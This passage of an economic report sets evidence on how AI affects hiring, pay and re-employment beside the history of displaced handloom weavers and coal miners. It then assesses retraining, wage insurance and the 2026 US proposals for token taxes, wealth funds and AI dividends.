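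The Danish records stop at the end of 2024, when workers mostly used AI by asking a chatbot for help, so they are less informative about what has happened since. In the American payroll data, more than a third of the gap between the most and least exposed jobs opened after that date. Comparing firms with and without AI would also miss some kinds of harm. A firm without AI may stop hiring because competitors that use it have taken its customers, or because its managers expect to need fewer junior staff soon.

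Workers' tasks changed more than their pay. About 17 percent of chatbot users at workplaces with AI initiatives had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing policies for AI use. Most users said they spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. The 17 percent figure supports the idea that technology creates new tasks, but it is too early to tell whether those tasks will provide many jobs.

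The evidence suggests that AI has reduced hiring of young people for AI-exposed office jobs, at least since 2025. It does not show by how much, and schooling during the pandemic or remote work may explain much of the shortfall in hiring.

### Pay in exposed jobs

American hourly pay rose 3 percent in the year to November 2026 while prices rose 3.7 percent, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Real pay therefore fell, but inflation reduced it for workers in every kind of job.

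There is little sign so far that pay has fallen behind in AI-exposed jobs. In the ADP payroll records, base pay has followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations, and the starting pay of young new hires shows no clear relationship with exposure. Among people who stayed at the same firm, real pay grew slightly more slowly in more exposed jobs. The records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which are a large part of pay in many exposed professions. Firms also rarely cut salaries, so lower demand for office staff may reduce hiring long before it reduces pay.

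Freelance translators, illustrators and copywriters are the group most likely to repeat the weavers' experience, because they also sell their work by the piece. None of these sources would detect a fall in their rates, because ADP's records and the Danish earnings data cover employees and California's claims leave out the self-employed.

### Finding work again

Data on displaced workers are only starting to appear. Pierfrancesco Mei, an economist at Goldman Sachs, studied Americans who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025. Lichtenberg reports that they took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Mei considers this similar to what happened to workers displaced by earlier technologies since 1979.

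These workers lost jobs exposed to AI, but AI may not have caused all the job losses. If office hiring is weak for other reasons, they would take longer to find work even without AI. A month's delay is a small loss, about 0.08 years of pay. After earlier layoffs, most of the loss came from lower pay in later jobs, and nobody has yet measured that pay loss for people displaced by AI.

Pay after job loss has worsened for workers in general. Of people who lost a full-time job between 2023 and 2025 after at least three years in it, and then found another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent in the previous survey, which covered 2021 to 2023. Employers were struggling to find staff for part of that earlier period, so weaker hiring may explain more of the drop than AI does.

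Older workers have been set back more than younger ones, as the telephone operators' experience would suggest. Workers aged 35 and over who lost exposed jobs took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, while younger ones took three weeks longer. Mei finds this encouraging for recent graduates. But the younger workers he studied had already held a job, whereas the shortfall in the payroll records is among people who cannot get a first job. AI could therefore make it harder for beginners to start a career and for older workers to resume one, while most people in between notice little change.

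The calm may also depend on the economy continuing to grow. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs says companies have historically saved layoffs from automation for downturns (Lichtenberg, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, 2026). Firms that have learned to manage with fewer juniors may find in a recession that they can also manage with fewer experienced staff. If most job losses come then, past layoffs suggest that each displaced worker would lose about twice as much pay as in good times.

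## What support for displaced workers has achieved

Governments can reduce displaced workers' losses by slowing job cuts or by giving people money, training or new work. If past governments did little of this, weak support caused part of the harm to weavers and miners, and AI automation need not be as harmful.

### What Parliament refused the handloom weavers

The weavers campaigned for a legal minimum wage for more than 25 years. In 1795 the House of Commons gave a minimum-wage bill its second reading without opposition, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, and many small cotton manufacturers supported the weavers' petition in 1808. But a Commons committee unanimously rejected a minimum wage that year as "wholly inadmissible in principle" and impossible to enforce. In 1811 another committee objected that it would violate people's freedom to sell their labour on whatever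 terms they chose.

A third committee examined the weavers' distress in 1834 and 1835, and this one recommended a minimum rate of pay. Only 25 of its 67 members attended the vote on the report, and 15 supported it. John Maxwell, a Scottish member of Parliament (MP), then asked permission to introduce a bill under which manufacturers in each district would set binding rates. The Commons refused by 129 votes to 41, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

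The government objected mainly that Parliament could not fix wages in one trade without fixing them in all. John Bowring, an MP with many weavers among his constituents, made more practical arguments. If the legal rate was 10 shillings, a starving weaver who could find work only at 9 would still take it. A higher rate would also give manufacturers another reason to buy power looms. The law had fixed silk weavers' pay in Spitalfields, London, until the 1820s, and much of the trade had moved to cheaper towns. In Lyon, manufacturers broke an agreed scale of pay within a week, and the dispute ended in an armed revolt.

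These arguments were good by 1835, when power looms were common and raising the price of handwoven cloth would have shifted more orders to the mills. They were weaker in 1808 because, on Allen's figures, mills could not profitably undercut handweavers earning a labourer's wage until about 1820. A minimum wage near that level might have kept established weavers out of poverty for a decade, although it would have shut some newcomers out of the trade.

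None of these arguments ruled out giving the weavers money. William Gillon, who supported the bill, pointed out that Parliament had just voted £20 million to compensate West Indian slave owners for abolition, and offered to second an equal grant to the weavers. Another supporter said that 800,000 people lived by weaving of all kinds. A £20 million grant would have given each of them £25, or about a year and three-quarters of pay at the 5½ shillings a week that Maxwell quoted. Opponents of the bill instead suggested lower taxes, cheaper bread and other occupations for the weavers' children. Parliament could have afforded to make the weavers much less poor, even though it was too late by 1835 to save handloom weaving.

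An earlier committee had proposed paying for some handloom weavers to emigrate. In 1827 the Select Committee on Emigration's *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers* put the cost of settling just over 1,200 families in North America at £75,000, or about £62 a family. That was nearly four years of an average cotton weaver's pay in 1830. The plan would have moved at most 7,000 people, including children, when 240,000 people wove cotton by hand.

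### What poor relief paid for

Most weavers who could not live on their earnings had to ask the parish for help. *'Individual, Illegal, and Unjust Purposes'* (Dryburgh, 2003) examines about 2,000 applications for relief in Bolton between 1820 and 1825. Weekly cash payments averaged 2 shillings and 1 penny, while a survey of Lancashire weavers in 1833 put bare subsistence at 2 shillings and 6 pence a person. Nearly half of the applications were for rent, and the relief committee granted 44 percent of those outright. Dryburgh thinks self-interest partly explains this, since many committee members were landlords themselves. Only 12 applications were for help to leave Bolton.

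Parishes also topped up low wages. Oldham did not do this in 1824, but by 1833 the spread of the power loom had forced more weavers there to rely on it. Because officials knew the piece rate, they could work out what a hard-working weaver would earn and pay an allowance on top. This kept families alive, but it also paid them to stay in a dying trade and made it easier for merchants to keep rates low.

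The money for relief came from a local property tax, which ran short where people needed it most. The 1827 committee found that relief funds in the weaving districts were nearly exhausted and that some of the poorer taxpayers now needed relief themselves. A national tax could have drawn on places that had gained from cheap cloth.

### Redundancy pay for British miners

The miners got much more support. In 1984 a minister described their redundancy terms as the best for any major industrial group in Britain (Hansard, 1984). A man of 54 could receive lump sums of over £24,000 and, if he remained unemployed, about £80 a week until he was 65, rising with the cost of living. Together these payments would have replaced roughly two-thirds of an average miner's pay over the eleven years.

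Men under 50 normally got no weekly payments, and men who left from 1987 onwards got only a lump sum. The table compares the average lump sums reported in Hansard, converted to 2000 prices, with the £355 a week that the miners in Rud and colleagues' study had earned.

| Year | Average lump sum | In 2000 prices | Years of a miner's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–86 | £11,000 | about £20,000 | 1.1 |
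| 1987 | £15,300 | about £26,000 | 1.4 |
| 1994 | £25,670 | about £30,000 | 1.6 |

On the more cautious estimate, a miner lost four years of pay, so the lump sum covered between a quarter and two-fifths of the loss. It covered a larger share of his lost take-home pay, because he would have paid tax on his wages. Redundancy pay therefore helped substantially, but it did much more to support a man of 54 until retirement than to compensate a man of 40 for a lost career.

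### Disability benefits as unplanned support

Disability benefits provided much of the longer-term support, although nobody had designed them for this. In *The Long Shadow of Job Loss*, Beatty and Fothergill (2020) report that the number of people on incapacity benefits in Britain rose from about 750,000 to over 2.5 million by the early 2000s. They estimate that 1.15 million of the 2002 claimants would have been working if jobs had been plentiful. In 2008 the English coalfields had about 8 percent of the country's population but 12 percent of its incapacity claimants.

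These benefits gave people an income for years, but only if they were unable to work, and did little to get them back into a job. *Changes in unemployment and permanent sickness in England's East Midlands coalfields, 1971–2011* (Sinnett and Norman, 2024) finds that unemployment there fell while the gap in permanent sickness between coalfields and other areas widened. Beatty and Fothergill think the loss of jobs in one generation left people in the next outside the labour market.

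Governments can also easily withdraw support that they never promised as compensation. An article for the Regional Studies Association estimates that welfare reforms and benefit cuts took £32.6 billion from the former coalfields between 2010 and 2021.

### Rebuilding the coalfields

Money to create new jobs in the coalfields came late. The government began its main programme for old colliery sites in 1996, a decade after the first wave of closures, and its fund for growing businesses in 2004. The National Audit Office's *Regenerating the English Coalfields* (2009) found that three national initiatives had spent £630 million, and that since 2002–03 the coalfields had gained about 8,000 more jobs than national trends would have produced. England had lost 193,000 mining jobs since 1981.

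That works out at about £79,000 for each extra job. The figure exaggerates the cost, since the money also paid for cleaning up derelict land and building community centres. But the number of extra jobs is uncertain too. *Coalfield Regeneration* (Overman, 2010) recounts that a committee of MPs complained in 2010 that the department in charge had no robust assessment of how many additional jobs it had created.

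Little of the money went on helping people into work. One of the three initiatives, a charitable trust, spent £61 on employment projects for each mining job lost in the North East and £37 in the North West. Few coalfield communities had access to training aimed at the new jobs on the old colliery sites.

New employers eventually came to the former coalfields. Warehouses there now employ more than 175,000 people, almost as many as coal did just before the 1984–85 strike (Fothergill, Gore and Leather, *The State of the Coalfields 2024*). By 2024, nearly all the former miners had reached pension age.

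### Slower closures in Germany and the Netherlands

West Germany cut its mining workforce more gradually than Britain did. Hard-coal mining employed about 187,000 people there in 1980 and 58,000 in 2000, a fall of 6 percent a year, compared with 15 percent a year in Britain between 1980 and 1994. The last mine, in the Ruhr, closed in December 2018. From the late 1960s most Ruhr mines belonged to one company, which could move men from a closing pit to one that was still working. Men who worked underground could retire from about the age of 50 on a payment that lasted until their pension began. Very few miners went straight from a pit into unemployment.

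In the mid-1990s the subsidies came to roughly DM 10 billion a year, or more than DM 100,000 for each miner, which was probably more than the miner earned. Paying miners to stay at home would have cost less, though it would not have kept their suppliers in business.

The Dutch government announced in 1965 that Limburg's coal mines would close, and the last one shut in 1974. It promised replacement jobs, helped to bring in a car factory and moved national offices to the region, while the state mining company expanded into chemicals. There were too few new jobs, and many older miners ended up on disability benefits, as in Britain.

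No study seems to have compared the lifetime earnings of Ruhr, Limburg and British miners, so nobody can say how much income the German approach saved. It must have prevented much of the income loss from unemployment. But British miners lost more through lower pay than through lack of work, and closing mines slowly does not by itself raise pay in other industries. Early retirement spared older men the drop in pay. It did less for the next generation, and unemployment in the Ruhr has stayed above the German average.

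### Whether retraining works

In the United States, Trade Adjustment Assistance offered training to people who had lost their jobs to imports and extended their unemployment benefits while they trained. A 2012 evaluation matched participants with similar unemployed people and found that participants were still earning less than their matches four years later. But people who sign up for long training may have worse prospects to begin with, which matching can miss.

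The economist Benjamin Hyman made a better comparison by using differences between the government investigators who decided whether groups of laid-off workers qualified for support. Some investigators approved many more cases than others, and groups were assigned to them almost at random, so Hyman could compare similar workers who differed mainly in how lenient their investigator was. Workers who qualified gave up about $10,000 in earnings while training, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who didn't qualify. For someone who used to earn $50,000, that is a year of pay, a large part of the 1.7 years of pay that workers lose in an ordinary mass layoff. By the end of the ten years, those who qualified were no longer earning more per year than those who didn't.

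Ordinary training grants have done less. In a large trial under the Workforce Investment Act, researchers randomly assigned people at American job centres to different levels of help. After two and a half years, people who could get training grants earned no more than those offered only advice and help with job hunting, although many in the second group had found training elsewhere. Personal help from staff did raise earnings.

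Programmes that train people for particular employers' vacancies have the best results. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed several randomised trials and found that earnings rose by roughly 12 to 34 percent. These programmes chose motivated applicants, mostly low-paid and often young, so the results may not apply to a 55-year-old bookkeeper. Some also train people for computer support and office jobs, which AI could take over before workers have gained much from the training.

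### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. The American version, part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, covered workers aged 50 or over whose new job paid less than $50,000. It paid half the difference for up to two years, with a maximum of $10,000 in total. Someone whose pay fell from $45,000 to $35,000 would have received $5,000 a year. Unlike the parish allowances in Oldham, the subsidy went to people who had left their old job.

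Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers who were just old enough to qualify when they lost their jobs with workers who were slightly too young. Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the next two years, and total earnings by about $18,000 over four years. They estimate that the scheme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

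A Canadian trial in the 1990s made a more generous offer but had a smaller effect. It paid people who found full-time work within six months 75 percent of their lost earnings for up to two years, and it raised full-time employment by only about 4 percentage points. Wage insurance is promising, but two years of payments cannot make up for a permanent pay cut. Paying half of the difference for two years covers only 5 percent of the loss if pay stays down for twenty years. Most of the benefit comes from getting people back to work sooner, which can happen only if employers are hiring.

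### The main proposals in 2026

The more cautious bills that American politicians have proposed in response to AI would collect better data and test training schemes. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* describes six of them and questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, or expand training fast enough if many people lose their jobs at once.

The larger plans come mostly from progressive Democrats and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, according to Fortune (2026). Several would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies count to measure use. Representative Casar of Texas, who leads the House progressives, argues that training alone during mass unemployment would be "like offering swimming lessons to passengers of the Titanic". He wants the government to create jobs as fast as AI eliminates them, and to adjust the tax rate to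 cover the cost. ModernAction (2026) lists the work his bill would fund.

Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on leading AI companies, including OpenAI, according to Allwork.Space. Common Dreams reports that the bill is meant to give the public a direct stake in those companies. The Hill describes a plan from Senator Elizabeth Warren, and Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) covers one from Bores, a New York politician who was running for Congress.

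| Backer | Source of money | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Casar and Valerie Foushee | Tax on AI tokens | Jobs in building, infrastructure, child care and elder care |
| Ron Wyden | New excise tax and changes to how data centres are taxed | Partly, help for displaced workers |
| Elizabeth Warren | Taxes on AI companies and on wealth | A jobs guarantee, free education, apprenticeships and better unemployment insurance |
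| Bernie Sanders | One-time tax on leading AI companies | A public wealth fund |
| Alex Bores | Token tax, public shares in AI companies and other tax changes | Cash payments if AI displaces many workers |

### If displacement is narrow

If AI displaces a few million people while other employers are hiring, past results best support wage insurance and training for specific vacancies. If 4 million Americans lost their jobs and each drew the full $10,000 of wage insurance, the cost would be $40 billion, or about 0.2 percent of one year's American wages. Ten years of payments at the same rate would cost about 1.1 percent of a year's wages in total.

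Such a scheme should probably cover every displaced worker, whatever the cause. Trade Adjustment Assistance required investigators to decide whether imports had caused a job loss, and proving that AI had caused one would be even harder. If workers needed that proof, a bookkeeper whose firm lost its clients to a competitor using AI might never qualify.

A cash dividend for everyone would be a poor way to help this group. Paying $1,000 a month to 270 million adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, nearly a fifth of all American wages, and most of it would go to people who had lost nothing. Bores avoids this problem by making payments depend on economic triggers. Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* lists among them a lasting fall in the share of people working or looking for work, and falling wages in affected sectors. The first would detect what happened to British miners better than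 the unemployment rate, because many of them stopped looking for work. The second could have detected the collapse in weavers' pay. But a national measure can easily miss a small group, and the British pit closures displaced less than 1 percent of the country's workers.

Casar's tax would respond to unemployment, so it could miss such people too. The jobs it funds would also suit some displaced workers better than others. A former secretary in her late fifties could perhaps work in child care, but probably not on a building site.

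### If displacement is broad

Wage insurance and retraining would help much less if most office occupations shrank at the same time, because both depend on other employers having jobs to offer. People would then need income support or publicly funded work, possibly for years, while wages became a smaller part of the tax base.

Whether governments could afford this support depends on growth. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40, and the government taxes wages at 30 percent and owners' income at 15 percent. It collects 24. If workers' share falls to 45 percent and output does not grow, revenue drops to about 22 just as more people need help. If output grows by a third, as in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, wages still total 60 and revenue rises to 29. But all the growth goes to owners, so a government that taxed only wages would collect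 nothing extra.

A public wealth fund fits this case well because its income rises with profits, but it would own only part of the gains. If competition drove down the price of AI, the profits might go to chip makers or firms that use AI, and a stake in OpenAI would not capture them. A general tax on profits would reach more of them, wherever they arose.

A token tax would raise money as long as people used AI, but it would also discourage them from using it. Casar sees slower adoption as partly an advantage, and judging by the German mines, extra time can protect people already in an occupation. But the tax would apply to AI that helps a nurse as well as to software that replaces a clerk. It would also need frequent adjustment, since a fixed charge per token could become trivial if each task took fewer tokens, or prohibitive if AI agents used many more.

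Britain waited until 1996 to start its main coalfield programme, and by then many miners had already left the labour market. Unemployment insurance can start paying within weeks because the rules and offices already exist, but a wealth fund might take years to earn enough to support anyone. If AI displaced workers within five years, a government would probably have to borrow for the first payments and repay the debt from taxes on profits.
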